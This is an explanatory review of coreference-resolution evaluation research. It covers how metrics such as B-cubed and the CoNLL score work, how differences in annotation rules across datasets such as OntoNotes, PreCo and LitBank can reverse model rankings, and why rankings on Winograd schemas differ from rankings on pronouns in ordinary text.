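To score single kinds of mention, Porada and colleagues used B-cubed, which goes through mentions one at a time instead of counting links. For a mention s, let G(s) be the group of mentions that annotators put together with s, including s itself, and let P(s) be the group that the model put together with it. With M as the set of annotated mentions and M′ as the set of predicted ones,

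recall = (1/|M|) × Σ |G(s) ∩ P(s)| / |G(s)|, summed over every s in M;

precision = (1/|M′|) × Σ |G(s) ∩ P(s)| / |P(s)|, summed over every s in M′.

A mention that appears on only one side adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the average.

In "Ada is a surgeon. She likes her job," PreCo's rules group "Ada", "a surgeon", "she" and "her" together. A model that has learned OntoNotes's rules would group only "Ada", "she" and "her". Everything it predicts is right, so its precision is 100%. For each of those three mentions, it finds three of the four group members, and for "a surgeon" it finds none, so its recall is (3/4 + 3/4 + 3/4 + 0) / 4, or 56%, and its F1 is 72%. Missing one phrase out of four lowers recall by 44 points because it also leaves the other three mentions with an incomplete group.

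In the reverse case, a model trained on PreCo and tested under OntoNotes's rules groups all four mentions. The annotators grouped three, so recall is 100% and precision is 56%. The same disagreement lowers recall on PreCo and precision on OntoNotes.

Porada and colleagues restricted B-cubed to one kind of mention by averaging over only mentions of that kind, while still comparing whole groups. In the first version of the example, "a surgeon" is the only noun with "a" or "an", so restricting recall to such nouns lowers it from 56% to zero.

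For total scores, they also reported the CoNLL score, which is the average of the F1s from MUC, B-cubed and CEAF. MUC is based on the links that hold each group together, while CEAF matches whole predicted groups with whole annotated ones. In the first version of the Ada example, MUC is 80%, B-cubed 72% and CEAF 86%, so the CoNLL score is 79%. The CoNLL score became the standard after a 2012 competition on OntoNotes, which Pradhan, Moschitti and colleagues (2012) describe in *CoNLL-2012 Shared Task*. Porada notes that researchers dispute the score and that no empirical finding motivated averaging these three measures.

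### One program, three training sets

The program was LingMess, a specialised coreference system built on a language model named Longformer. Porada and colleagues trained it with the same settings on OntoNotes, PreCo and Phrase Detectives, so the three models differ in their training data and not in their design. (They also tested LinkAppend, a larger OntoNotes-trained model that beats LingMess on most of the datasets but not on LitBank.)

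The table gives CoNLL F1 for all mentions and B-cubed F1 for generic nouns. ON, PC and PD stand for the models trained on OntoNotes, PreCo and Phrase Detectives.

| Test set | All: ON | All: PC | All: PD | Generic: ON | Generic: PC | Generic: PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 80.9 | 55.4 | 43.3 | 54.1 | 14.0 | 19.7 |
| OntoGUM | 66.7 | 52.9 | 48.9 | 20.4 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| PreCo | 64.5 | 77.1 | 50.8 | 12.0 | 70.5 | 50.9 |
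| Phrase Detectives | 70.8 | 60.9 | 44.3 | 8.3 | 42.9 | 44.4 |
| LitBank | 65.5 | 50.9 | 36.6 | 5.7 | 16.5 | 13.2 |
| ARRAU | 59.4 | 53.5 | 38.1 | 7.3 | 48.4 | 40.2 |
| MMC | 61.4 | 55.6 | 45.2 | 16.6 | 53.0 | 34.8 |

The OntoNotes-trained model has the highest overall score on every dataset except PreCo. On generic nouns it leads only on OntoNotes and OntoGUM, the two datasets that follow the annotation rules it was trained on. On Phrase Detectives it beats the PreCo-trained model by 70.8 to 60.9 overall but loses by 8.3 to 42.9 on generic nouns. The overall and generic-noun rankings of all three models on that dataset are exact opposites, with a tau of −1. The switch from CoNLL scores overall to B-cubed scores on generic nouns doesn't cause the reversal, because both metrics give the same overall ranking on all seven datasets.

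Generic nouns make up only 296 (9%) of the 3,259 annotated mentions in the Phrase Detectives test set, so a very low score on them has a limited effect on the total score. The PreCo-trained model might still be the better choice for processing encyclopaedia articles about bicycles in general.

The label "generic" is loose here because Porada and colleagues followed OntoNotes's formal test, which covers any noun phrase with "a" or "an" and any plural without an article. One of their examples links "a farm" to "a dairy farm", both referring to a particular farm that a couple once owned. The low scores on these nouns therefore partly reflect how models handle indefinite phrases about particular things.

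The results on ARRAU and MMC fit the differences in annotation rules, since annotators of both could link generic nouns more freely than OntoNotes annotators could. The LitBank result fits less well, because its annotators followed OntoNotes in not linking generic nouns to each other, yet the PreCo-trained model still scores higher on these nouns, 16.5 to 5.7. However, both scores are low, and LitBank's test set has only 91 such mentions.

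Precision and recall give better evidence that the rules matter. On OntoNotes's generic nouns, the PreCo-trained model has a recall of 52.9%, slightly above the 47.0% of the model trained on OntoNotes itself. But its precision is 8.1%, against 63.8%, because it adds many mentions that OntoNotes's annotators didn't mark. Copular predicates are a more extreme case. OntoNotes's test set has 12 annotated mentions of them, and the PreCo-trained model predicts 1,158. In one sentence that identifies a studio guest as a professor, the model links the two mentions, which is correct under PreCo's rules and an error under OntoNotes's.

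In the other direction, the OntoNotes-trained model scores 0.8 on PreCo's copular predicates and 5.0 on its compound modifiers, while the PreCo-trained model scores 63.7 and 77.1. Together with generic nouns and nested mentions, these two types make up as much as 34% of PreCo's annotated mentions. Differences in annotation rules could therefore explain a large part of the gap in total scores on PreCo.

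Rough checks on the two remaining differences, verb phrases and appositives, give similar results. On OntoNotes, the models trained on PreCo and Phrase Detectives never link a verb phrase. The model trained on OntoNotes rarely does, with a recall of 15.2%, but its links are always correct. On appositives in OntoNotes, it scores 67.0, compared with 13.3 for the PreCo model and 25.0 for the Phrase Detectives model.

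### Other explanations for the gaps

These results show only a correlation between scores and annotation rules, because changing the training set also changed the genre, the number of examples and the care taken in annotation. For instance, PreCo has nearly eight times as many words as OntoNotes.

The model trained on Phrase Detectives shows how much these other factors can matter. It comes last on its own dataset, with 44.3 against 70.8 for the OntoNotes-trained model. The cause could be errors by the game's players or the fuller rules that the experts used for the test documents. On compound modifiers, it scores zero on six datasets and 100 on MMC, but MMC's test set contains only seven of them.

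Several other counts are almost as small. Phrase Detectives and LitBank have ten copular mentions each, so one or two answers could change a model's score on them a lot. The categories also contain errors. Experts had analysed the grammar of OntoNotes and OntoGUM, but for the other five datasets Porada and colleagues used an automatic parser to decide which mentions were copular or compound. They tested whether the gap between models was larger for a given kind of mention than for all mentions, but at a significance level of 0.1, so about one test in ten would find a difference where none existed.

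Rankings may also reverse depending on whether models have to find the mentions themselves. In an earlier experiment, Bamman and colleagues, like Porada and colleagues, trained one program on OntoNotes and on PreCo and tested both versions on LitBank. But they supplied LitBank's own mentions, so the models only had to group them, and the PreCo-trained version scored higher, 78.8 to 72.9. In Porada and colleagues' study, where the models had to find the mentions as well, the OntoNotes-trained version scored higher, 65.5 to 50.9.

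Supplying the mentions removes the penalty for marking things that LitBank leaves out, which the PreCo-trained model probably does more often. Bamman and colleagues also counted singletons, things that a text mentions only once, while Porada and colleagues left them out. That doesn't explain the reversal, because the PreCo-trained version still led on B-cubed, by 69.7 to 63.3, when singletons were excluded. The two studies used different programs, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it suggests that the better training set for LitBank depends on whether "coreference resolution" includes finding the mentions.

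A cleaner experiment would annotate the same texts under two sets of rules and keep everything else fixed. Porada and colleagues similarly suggest comparing datasets that differ as little as possible. They think scoring only the kinds of coreference that every dataset includes is less promising, because it's not always clear whether a dataset includes a given kind, and researchers would still have to say what they were trying to measure.

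### OntoGUM and the same rules applied twice

OntoGUM should come close to such a comparison, since it is meant to follow OntoNotes's rules exactly. Zhu, Pradhan and Zeldes (2021) describe in *Anatomy of OntoGUM* how they made it from GUM, a dataset with broader annotations. A program deletes whatever OntoNotes would leave out, in a fixed order. For instance, it cuts links to copular predicates, then removes certain nested mentions, and finally drops any mention no longer linked to another. To check the result, three annotators, one of them from the original OntoNotes project, annotated three of the documents from scratch. Their annotations agreed with the program's roughly as well as human annotators of OntoNotes agree with each other, with a CoNLL score of about 92. The program got eight of the 371 mentions wrong.

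The OntoNotes-trained LingMess scores 55.6 on nested mentions in OntoNotes and zero in OntoGUM, while LinkAppend drops from 54.1 to 3.8. OntoGUM's test set contains only two annotated nested mentions, so the zero by itself means little. The low count is more informative, because OntoNotes's test set has 247 nested mentions among 19,764, and at that rate OntoGUM's 2,707 mentions would include about 34.

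Porada and colleagues examined the nested mentions that models predicted but OntoGUM lacked. In many of them, a pronoun sits inside the phrase it refers to, and Zhu and colleagues' program deletes mentions of this kind. LinkAppend, for example, linked "itself" to "the bed itself" and "its" to "a Bart station all its own", and Porada and colleagues consider both links correct. Porada conjectures in a thesis that the gap may arise partly because people annotated OntoNotes directly while fixed rules produced OntoGUM, but says this needs more examples. Zhu and colleagues could easily have missed the problem in their check, since 371 mentions would include only about five nested ones at OntoNotes's rate.

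Nested mentions are too rare to explain the lower total scores on OntoGUM. Unfamiliar genres may explain part of the gap, but Zhu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that they explain all of it. In their tests, an older model trained on OntoNotes scored 79.6 on OntoNotes and 64.6 on OntoGUM. It scored 60.6 on OntoGUM's news articles, even though news should have been its most familiar genre.

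## How a cautious coreference model overtakes a stronger one

LinkAppend scores higher than the OntoNotes-trained LingMess on six of the seven coreference datasets. The exception is LitBank, the collection of excerpts from novels, where LingMess scores 65.5 and LinkAppend 64.3. Porada and colleagues suggest that LingMess may do better there because it predicts fewer mentions in general and LitBank's annotators marked only certain kinds of mentions.

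| Test set | LinkAppend: precision | LinkAppend: recall | LinkAppend: CoNLL F1 | LingMess: precision | LingMess: recall | LingMess: CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 82.9 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 82.6 | 79.2 | 80.9 |
| OntoGUM | 78.3 | 64.6 | 70.7 | 76.3 | 59.3 | 66.7 |
| LitBank | not reported | not reported | 64.3 | not reported | not reported | 65.5 |

LingMess trails LinkAppend mainly in recall, by 4.5 points on OntoNotes and 5.3 on OntoGUM. Its precision is slightly lower too, so it is cautious only in the sense that it predicts less, and its predictions are no more likely to be correct. The papers that introduced the models show a similar contrast on OntoNotes. *LingMess* (Otmazgin, Cattan and Goldberg, 2022) reports higher precision than recall for its model on all three measures that make up the CoNLL score, while *Coreference Resolution through a seq2seq Transition-Based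 System* (Bohnet, Alberti and Collins, 2022) reports higher recall than precision on all three for LinkAppend.

LitBank's six categories exclude objects such as rings, and Bamman and colleagues report that 83% of its 29,103 mentions refer to people. Suppose a text mentions a ring five times. A model that links all five mentions is correct under OntoNotes's rules. On LitBank, all five count as errors because they aren't in the answer key, whereas a model that misses the ring isn't penalized.

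### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and considers only whether a model finds mentions, not how it groups them. Suppose a text contains 100 mentions that corefer with another mention. Sixty belong to categories that the annotators marked, and the other 40 refer to things they didn't mark, such as rings, letters and storms.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct mentions in marked categories (of 60) | 54 | 51 |
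| Correct mentions in other categories (of 40) | 32 | 10 |
| Errors | 10 | 5 |
| F1 if all 100 mentions count | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| F1 if only the 60 count | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| F1 if only the 60 count and the scorer ignores predictions in other categories | 0.900 | 0.895 |

If all 100 count, model A makes 96 predictions and gets 86 right, so its F1 is 172/196, or about 0.88. Model B makes 66 predictions and gets 61 right, so its F1 is 122/166, or about 0.73. The two have almost the same precision (90% and 92%), but A's recall is 86% and B's is 61%.

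If only the 60 count, A's 32 correct mentions of rings and storms become errors. A's precision falls to 56%, while B's falls only to 77% because B found just ten such mentions. B now leads by 12 points, even though A still finds more of the 60.

The last row assumes that six of A's errors and three of B's are in the marked categories, such as a phrase the model mistook for a person. If the scorer ignores everything else the models predicted, A makes 60 predictions with 54 right and B makes 54 with 51 right, so A leads again, but narrowly.

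### The condition for a reversal

Let t be the number of B's predictions that are correct under a dataset's rules, p the number of its predictions and n the number of annotated mentions, so that B's F1 is 2t / (p + n). Suppose A makes Δp more predictions than B and has Δt more correct ones. A's F1 is then 2(t + Δt) / (p + n + Δp), which is higher than B's exactly when

Δt / Δp > F1(B) / 2.

A's extra predictions raise its F1 above B's if the net share of them that is correct exceeds half of B's F1. The ranking reverses when that share is above the threshold under full annotation but below it under narrower annotation.

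In the example, A makes 30 more predictions than B. Under full annotation, A has 25 more correct predictions than B, which is 83% of the 30 and above the 37% threshold. When only the 60 count, A has three more correct predictions, which is 10% of the 30 and below the 40% threshold.

The threshold can never be higher than 50%, so F1 penalizes extra guesses fairly lightly, and annotators have to leave many mentions unmarked before the cautious model wins. If each model had found the same share of the other 40 mentions as of the rest, A and B would have tied with about 16 of those 40 marked and 24 unmarked. A would have stayed ahead on a dataset that left out only a few minor categories.

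### Whether this explains the LitBank result

Porada and colleagues call their account a possible explanation, and Porada's thesis says that a tendency to under-predict "may incidentally lead to a better score". Neither the paper nor the thesis tests this explanation. Without precision and recall on LitBank, we can't tell whether LinkAppend lost points there by predicting too much.

A rough calculation shows that the explanation could work. If we treat the CoNLL figures as simple precision and recall, recall divided by precision gives the number of predictions per annotated item. For every 100 annotated items in OntoNotes, LinkAppend would make about 101 predictions and LingMess about 96, and nearly 90% of the extra five would be correct.

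Suppose that on LitBank LingMess makes 100 predictions for every 100 annotated items and LinkAppend again makes five more. LinkAppend's F1 would be 63.9 if all five were wrong and 64.9 if one were right. Its actual score is 64.3, so a surplus of the same size as on OntoNotes could explain this score only if hardly any of the extra predictions matched LitBank's annotations. The surplus could well be larger on LitBank, where a model can link many things that the annotators left out, and then more of the extra predictions could be right.

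Singletons, which make up 17% of LitBank's mentions, don't affect the comparison because Porada and colleagues excluded them. For the same reason, a phrase that isn't marked in LitBank, such as one referring to a ring, lowers a model's score only if the model links it to another phrase.

The 1.2-point lead could also be due to chance, since it comes from only ten excerpts with 2,267 scored mentions. If the score is treated as an average over excerpts, the lead would be statistically significant only if the gap between the models had a standard deviation below about 1.7 points across novels. Porada and colleagues cite the reversal as a sign that model rankings have limited convergent validity, but one small reversal among seven datasets is weak evidence for that. Their results on generic nouns, where gaps exceed 30 points, are much stronger evidence.

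More test data is readily available. Because LitBank is small, researchers often train and test on it in ten rounds, holding back a different ten excerpts for testing each time, as in *Efficient Seq2seq Coreference Resolution Using Entity Representations* (2025). LinkAppend and LingMess were trained on OntoNotes, so both could be tested on all 100 excerpts without retraining. A 1.2-point lead would then be unlikely to be due to chance if its standard deviation across excerpts was below about 6 points.

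### Other differences between the two models

LinkAppend may instead have trouble with long texts. LitBank's excerpts average 2,105 words, more than four times the length of OntoNotes documents. LinkAppend takes in up to 3,000 word pieces at a time, including the brackets that record its earlier decisions, and drops the beginning of any text that doesn't fit. LinkAppend's F1 on the OntoNotes development set is 83.2 overall but 74.9 on the 12 longest documents.

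There are two reasons to doubt that this explains the reversal. Bamman and colleagues found that 95% of repeated proper names in LitBank come within 78 mentions of the previous reference to the same entity, and an average excerpt has about 291 mentions. Losing the opening would therefore rarely hide the previous reference. Bohnet and colleagues also found that two older models lose 9 and 10 points on the longest documents, slightly more than LinkAppend does. They give no such figures for LingMess, so it might still cope better with length.

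Differences in the information supplied with the text seem an even less likely cause. LinkAppend's training input included each document's genre and the names of speakers. Toshniwal, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *On Generalization in Coreference Resolution*, trained another coreference model on OntoNotes with and without these details. Its score on LitBank stayed between 54.6 and 54.8, although speaker names raised its score on television dialogue by about 9 points.

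Size and design are harder to rule out as explanations. LinkAppend uses a language model with 13 billion parameters and writes out its links as text, one sentence at a time. Training it took about two days on 128 of Google's TPU chips, while Porada and colleagues trained each LingMess model in under a day on a single graphics processor. They suggest that LingMess may have underfitted OntoNotes, meaning that it learned the dataset's patterns incompletely and so missed some links. But when Otmazgin and colleagues removed one of LingMess's scoring components, it found fewer mentions, so its low recall could come partly from its design. Separating the effects of size and design would require retraining both designs with language models of similar size, as Porada does in a later experiment.

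### Similar reversals in other experiments

Toshniwal and colleagues found a related reversal on quiz questions in which annotators had marked only titles, authors, characters and answers. Among models trained on a single dataset, the LitBank model scored highest overall at 50.5, ahead of the PreCo model at 46.5 and the OntoNotes model at 36.4. When they left out singletons, the LitBank model came last at 41.2, behind the PreCo model at 50.3 and the OntoNotes model at 43.9.

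They attribute its overall lead to better mention detection, because LitBank and the quiz dataset restrict mentions to similar categories. This supports the idea that a model can outscore another because it has learned what to ignore. But the advantage came mostly from singletons, which Porada and colleagues excluded, so it can't explain LingMess's lead on LitBank in the same way.

Gatti, Martinelli and Navigli (2026), in *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics*, scored mention finding and linking separately. They compared three versions of the coreference model Maverick, each trained on a different dataset (OntoNotes, LitBank or PreCo). The OntoNotes-trained version was worse than the LitBank-trained one at finding mentions as LitBank defines them, with an F1 of 0.74 against 0.92. But it was better at linking, scoring 0.89 against 0.80 when both were given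 the correct mentions.

The gap in mention finding is partly because OntoNotes-trained models don't predict singletons. The linking scores depend heavily on main characters, because a character with 50 mentions contributes 1,225 pairs. When Gatti and colleagues gave every category equal weight, the two versions tied at 0.53. Bamman and colleagues found that a PreCo-trained model was better than an OntoNotes-trained one at linking LitBank's correct mentions, but in Gatti and colleagues' test the OntoNotes-trained version led by 0.89 to 0.77. The programs and scoring methods differed, so it is unclear which training set produces better linking.

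Another experiment by Bamman and colleagues comes closer to testing the mechanism. They trained a mention detector on LitBank and gave its output to linking models trained on other datasets. The detector had learned which categories count in LitBank, so the linking models had few chances to lose points on rings. The PreCo-trained model scored 67.6 and the OntoNotes-trained one 62.9, the reverse of the order in Porada and colleagues' study, where each model detected its own mentions. This fits the mechanism, although the two studies used different programs.

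Gatti and colleagues also changed the annotation rules while keeping the texts the same. They had GPT-5.1 write three stories of about 2,000 words each, then annotated them by hand twice, once using only LitBank's categories and once without restricting the categories. They added each version to LitBank's training data and tested the resulting models on OntoNotes and PreCo. The average CoNLL score was 48.6 with no added stories, 48.3 with the restricted annotations and 51.1 with the unrestricted ones.

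Since the stories were identical, the 2.8-point difference between the last two models must come from the annotation rules or from chance variation in training. Most of the improvement was in finding mentions. So training on narrow annotations can make a model miss mentions, which lowers its score on datasets with broader rules. If this explanation is right, the model trained on unrestricted annotations should do worse than the other on LitBank.

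### Experiments that would test the explanation

The simplest way to check why LinkAppend scores lower than LingMess on LitBank would be to compare their precision and recall. If the reason is that LinkAppend links things that LitBank leaves out, it should have lower precision than LingMess and recall that is at least as high. If the reason is that it fails to link mentions of the same character across long texts, its recall should be lower.

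Researchers could test the explanation without differences in size and design by changing how cautious a single model is. LingMess scores each pair of mentions and links a mention to its best candidate only if the score is above zero. Lowering this cut-off would make it predict more links without retraining. If the explanation is right, this would hurt LingMess more on LitBank than on OntoNotes. LinkAppend has no such cut-off, but researchers could make it more likely to end each sentence's list of links, then compare the two models at the same number of predictions.

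Matching the number of predictions requires deciding whether to count singletons. In *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2026), where an entity is either a group of coreferring mentions or a singleton, systems predicted between 379 and 5,556 entities on a French LitBank test set. Annotators had marked 1,218. The lowest count came from a baseline that predicts no singletons. Singletons made up 69% of the annotated entities, and without them the annotators' count was about 375, close to the baseline's 379. Another system that predicted no singletons produced 1,413 entities, nearly four times the annotators' count without singletons.

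The most direct test would be type-filtered scoring, which ignores predictions outside the dataset's categories, as in the last row of the worked example. This requires a category for every mention that a model predicts. Gatti and colleagues use a program that labels names and common nouns with one of 29 categories, such as person, event or artefact. A mention takes the label of a phrase if the two overlap enough. The most common label in a group of coreferring mentions then applies to the whole group, including its pronouns.

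When they checked part of LitBank's test set by hand, the labels had a precision of 90% and a recall of 87%. Labels with that many errors may not be accurate enough for close comparisons. In the worked example, A's lead after filtering disappears if the filter lets through 3% of the predictions it should remove, because A has 36 of them and B has 12. At 10%, B leads by 0.885 to 0.874. A researcher could conclude that filtering had failed to restore the original ranking when the cause was errors in the labels.

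The labels also depend on the grouping. LitBank's annotators would mark "it" if it referred to a carriage but not if it referred to a ring, and the labelling program can only distinguish the two using the other mentions in the group. Gatti and colleagues checked the labels on correct groups, but a filter would have to work on groups predicted by a model. If a model wrongly merged a ring with its owner, the ring could be labelled "person" and stay in the score. About 12% of LitBank's mentions had no label, mostly because they were in groups containing only pronouns. The label for artefacts covers vehicles as well as rings, so it can't reproduce LitBank's boundary exactly, although vehicles are under 1% of LitBank's mentions.

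Even with perfect labels, a paired bootstrap over whole excerpts would be needed to show that LingMess's lead is real and that filtering changes it. The result would be most convincing if LingMess clearly led on all 100 excerpts but LinkAppend clearly led once the scorer ignored the other categories.

Whether to filter also depends on how people will use the model. A literary scholar following characters through a novel can discard the rings afterwards, so LinkAppend's extra links would do little harm and the filtered ranking would be more relevant. If another program automatically uses all the links and treats each one as a character or place, the extra links are errors and the unfiltered ranking is fairer.

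### Scoring only the categories that datasets share

When models are scored only on the categories that every dataset includes, their ranking can depend on which datasets are in the collection. For example, Toshniwal and colleagues' collection of eight datasets includes a set of television scripts in which annotators marked only people. Adding those scripts to Porada and colleagues' seven datasets would limit the comparison to people, which could change the ranking of the same models.

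The shared categories may also be the easier ones. On OntoNotes, Gatti and colleagues report a link F1 of 0.89 for people but only 0.68 for events. A ranking based on people would be a poor guide for someone who wants to track events in news reports. In the worked example, A finds 80% of the mentions in the other categories and B finds 25%. Filtering removes this difference, the largest between the two models, and leaves them almost tied at 0.900 and 0.895.

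Datasets that mark the same category may also link its mentions differently. In Melville's *Bartleby, the Scrivener*, the narrator complains about the shabby clothes of a clerk called Turkey and supposes that "a man of so small an income" couldn't afford both a shiny face and a shiny coat. The phrase is plainly about Turkey, but Bamman and colleagues treat it as a description of a kind of man, so they don't link it to him. Annotators with a looser rule could reasonably link the two. A category filter would keep the phrase because it describes a person, so a model's score could still depend on which rule it had learned.

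## Winograd sentences against pronouns in ordinary text

In *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task*, Porada and Cheung (2024) found that two strong systems ranked in one order on Winograd sentences, which researchers wrote as a hard test, and in the opposite order on pronouns from ordinary text. When models have to find the mentions themselves, annotators' choices about what to mark can reverse a ranking. Porada and Cheung avoided that problem by giving systems a pronoun and two possible answers.

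### Winograd schemas

The hard test was the Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the name to an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes it mean the demonstrators. The two sentences have the same grammatical structure, so readers presumably resolve the pronoun using what they know about why a council might refuse a permit.

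A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences like these that differ by only a word or two. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word points to the same answer in both sentences, so it is wrong in one of them. A program that always picks the nearest noun gets half right. Levesque also ruled out pairs that simple word associations could solve. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" doesn't qualify, since pills can't be pregnant.

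In a 2016 contest, no program did much better than chance. By late 2019, a system had scored 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. Kocijan and colleagues, two of whom helped to create the challenge, concluded that a system can solve the schemas without being able to reason with common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned one of them in 2011 that people would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence.

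### The challenge set assumption

Porada and Cheung asked a narrower question, which is whether success on Winograd schemas at least carries over to other pronouns. A challenge set is a collection of deliberately difficult cases of some broader task. Let C be a challenge set, D another dataset for the same task, and U(θ, C) the score of system θ on C. The challenge set assumption is that, for any two systems θ and φ,

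U(θ, C) > U(φ, C) ⟹ U(θ, D) > U(φ, D).

The hypothesis is that if one system beats another on the challenge set, it also beats that system on the other dataset. Without ties, this means a tau of 1 between the two rankings, so a single genuine reversal disproves it. Porada concedes in the thesis that this may oversimplify what researchers believe, but argues that it captures a common habit of treating success on hard cases as evidence of success on ordinary ones. Testing the weaker claim that the order is usually the same on both datasets would require many more systems.

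The difficulty of Winograd schemas doesn't by itself justify assuming that a system that solves them can also resolve pronouns in ordinary text, because the schemas leave out some of the skills this requires. They are deliberately written so that both candidates fit the pronoun grammatically. A system can therefore ignore gender and number without losing accuracy on the schemas, but it would make mistakes in ordinary text.

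### Eleven datasets in one format

Porada and Cheung converted 11 datasets to the same format, with a passage, a pronoun and two candidates, exactly one of which is right. Six contain naturally occurring pronouns. Four of these are OntoNotes, OntoGUM, PreCo and ARRAU, and the others are GAP, drawn from Wikipedia, and PDP, a small collection of pronoun problems found in existing texts. The other five resemble the Winograd challenge:

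- the original Winograd set;
- a version of it from SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests;
- DPR, which has looser rules about word associations;
- the sentences about people from Winogrande, a much larger set;
- KnowRef, whose creators used rules to alter posts from internet forums.

To build cases from the coreference datasets, they looked for 16 pronouns, such as "she", "its" and "those". They kept a case only if the pronoun's sentence and the two before it contained one right answer and at least one wrong one. If there were several wrong answers, they picked one at random. In a case from PreCo, a wife hears her husband coming home and "quickly hides her lover in the closet of her bedroom". The system has to decide whether the last "her" means the wife or the lover.

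When each pronoun has two candidate answers, guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the differences in annotation rules among OntoNotes, PreCo and OntoGUM matter much less. But this format excludes passages that mention the right answer more than once, so it tests only part of pronoun resolution.

### Llama against dcoref and Maverick

The assumption held in a comparison between Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, and dcoref, an older program that applies ten sets of hand-written rules. Llama was generally more accurate on both kinds of dataset, even without worked examples in its prompt. The exceptions were one prompt format that gave erratic results and PDP, which had only 33 usable cases. Other language models gave similar results. But this is a fairly easy test for the assumption because the two systems differ so much in ability.

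It failed for a more closely matched pair. Porada and Cheung gave Llama 3.1 70B 32 worked examples and compared it with Maverick, a specialised coreference system trained on OntoNotes. The table gives the share of correct answers for each system and for the two combined.

| Dataset | Cases | Maverick | Llama 3.1 70B | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 1,642 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| OntoGUM | 236 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
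| PreCo | 2,248 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| ARRAU | 411 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| GAP | 832 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| KnowRef | 3,061 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| DPR | 558 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| SuperGLUE Winograd | 146 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Original Winograd | 180 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Winogrande (people) | 209 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Maverick leads on all five sets of ordinary text, and Llama leads on every Winograd-like set except KnowRef. If the two systems' mistakes are unrelated, Maverick's lead on PreCo is about seven standard errors and Llama's lead on Winogrande is between four and five, so the reversal between those two datasets is clear. Llama's lead on the original Winograd set is about 2.5 standard errors, and Maverick's on OntoGUM is about two. The gaps on ARRAU, DPR and SuperGLUE could be due to chance. SuperGLUE also reuses sentences from the original Winograd set, so it adds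 little independent evidence.

Maverick leads by 14 points on KnowRef, the opposite of what the other Winograd-like sets would suggest. Porada and Cheung suggest that KnowRef's altered forum posts may still be more like ordinary text than like sentences written from scratch. That is plausible, but they offered this explanation after seeing the result. If it's right, the ranking depends on where the sentences come from, not on whether researchers call the dataset a challenge set.

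Porada and Cheung also fine-tuned the smaller Llama model on the training sentences from Winogrande and DPR. This sharpened the contrast between the two kinds of dataset, so training on Winograd-like sentences doesn't seem to be a good way to improve how a model handles pronouns in ordinary text.

### Combining the two systems

The combined system takes Maverick's answer if Maverick links the pronoun to more than one other phrase in the document, and otherwise takes Llama's. The idea is that Maverick is better with the people and things that a text mentions often, while Llama is better with those it mentions rarely. The combination matched or beat both Maverick and Llama on every dataset in the table except OntoNotes and KnowRef.

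Porada takes this as evidence that the two systems make different mistakes. If Maverick failed only where Llama also failed, switching to Llama could never help. The rule probably also works partly by separating the datasets, since a one-sentence Winograd problem rarely mentions anyone three times and would usually go to Llama. That would explain why the combination roughly matches the better system on each kind of dataset. The combination's gains over both systems on the same dataset are better evidence of different mistakes, but most are only one to three points. The gain on GAP, from 0.88 to 0.91, is the only one Porada and Cheung report as statistically significant.

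### Why the order might reverse

Porada and Cheung cite an estimate that up to 30% of the Winograd sentences appear in the training text of Llama and other language models. If Llama had memorised all of those, its overall score of 82% would mean it got only about 74% of the rest right, not far above Maverick's 71%. Memorisation could therefore explain most of Llama's lead on the original set, but it is a poor explanation for its 20-point lead on Winogrande, where estimated contamination is close to zero.

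Another possibility is that Llama gives too little weight to gender and number, which often settle the answer in ordinary text. Porada and Cheung tested this on ARRAU by adding statements to the prompt, such as one giving the grammatical gender of a name. Llama's accuracy was 0.86 without them, 0.87 with gender, 0.85 with number and 0.86 with entity type. Stating the correct answer raised it to 0.99, so Llama could use added information when it was decisive. These results are little evidence that Llama lacks the grammatical facts, though it might still give them too little weight. The test had only 179 cases, so a change of 0.01 is about two answers.

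Porada and Cheung suggest that Winograd schemas may suit language models because they can be solved by substitution. One can replace "they" with "the city councilmen" and then with "the demonstrators", and choose the more natural sentence. Judging which sentence is more natural is close to predicting likely text, which language models are trained to do. In ordinary text, substitution can remove useful information. For example, replacing "her" in "her bedroom" with a noun removes the clue that the owner is a woman. Porada and Cheung didn't test this explanation, but a study could check whether Llama's mistakes on ordinary pronouns are concentrated where substitution favours the wrong candidate.

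Maverick may also rely on habits of English that don't help on Winograd schemas. Kocijan and colleagues describe how these habits made schemas hard to write. After "Barbara has two sons, Carl and David, but Ann has no children", readers take "Her children" to mean Ann's, even though that makes no sense. Schema writers have to avoid such sentences, and pairing the sentences cancels any similar clue that remains. A system that had learned these habits from OntoNotes would do better on ordinary text but gain nothing on complete pairs of schemas. This explanation would fit the combined system's success in leaving frequently mentioned entities to Maverick, but it is also untested.

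The wording of the prompt affects the size of the gap. Porada and Cheung tried four prompt formats from earlier research and found that accuracy varied between them, so a better prompt might improve Llama's accuracy on ordinary text. When Llama had to write out its answer without a list of candidates, it scored near chance on OntoNotes, OntoGUM, PreCo and ARRAU, possibly because it had trouble reproducing the exact phrases. For the main comparison, Porada and Cheung took whichever candidate Llama gave the higher probability, which ruled out invalid answers.

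The treatment of invalid answers can change scores substantially. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLMs' Learning for Coreference Resolution*, studied a format in which a model copies a document and numbers each mention according to what it refers to. Models sometimes added words that weren't in the original. One model scored about 89 when the researchers left out those failures and 59 when they counted them.

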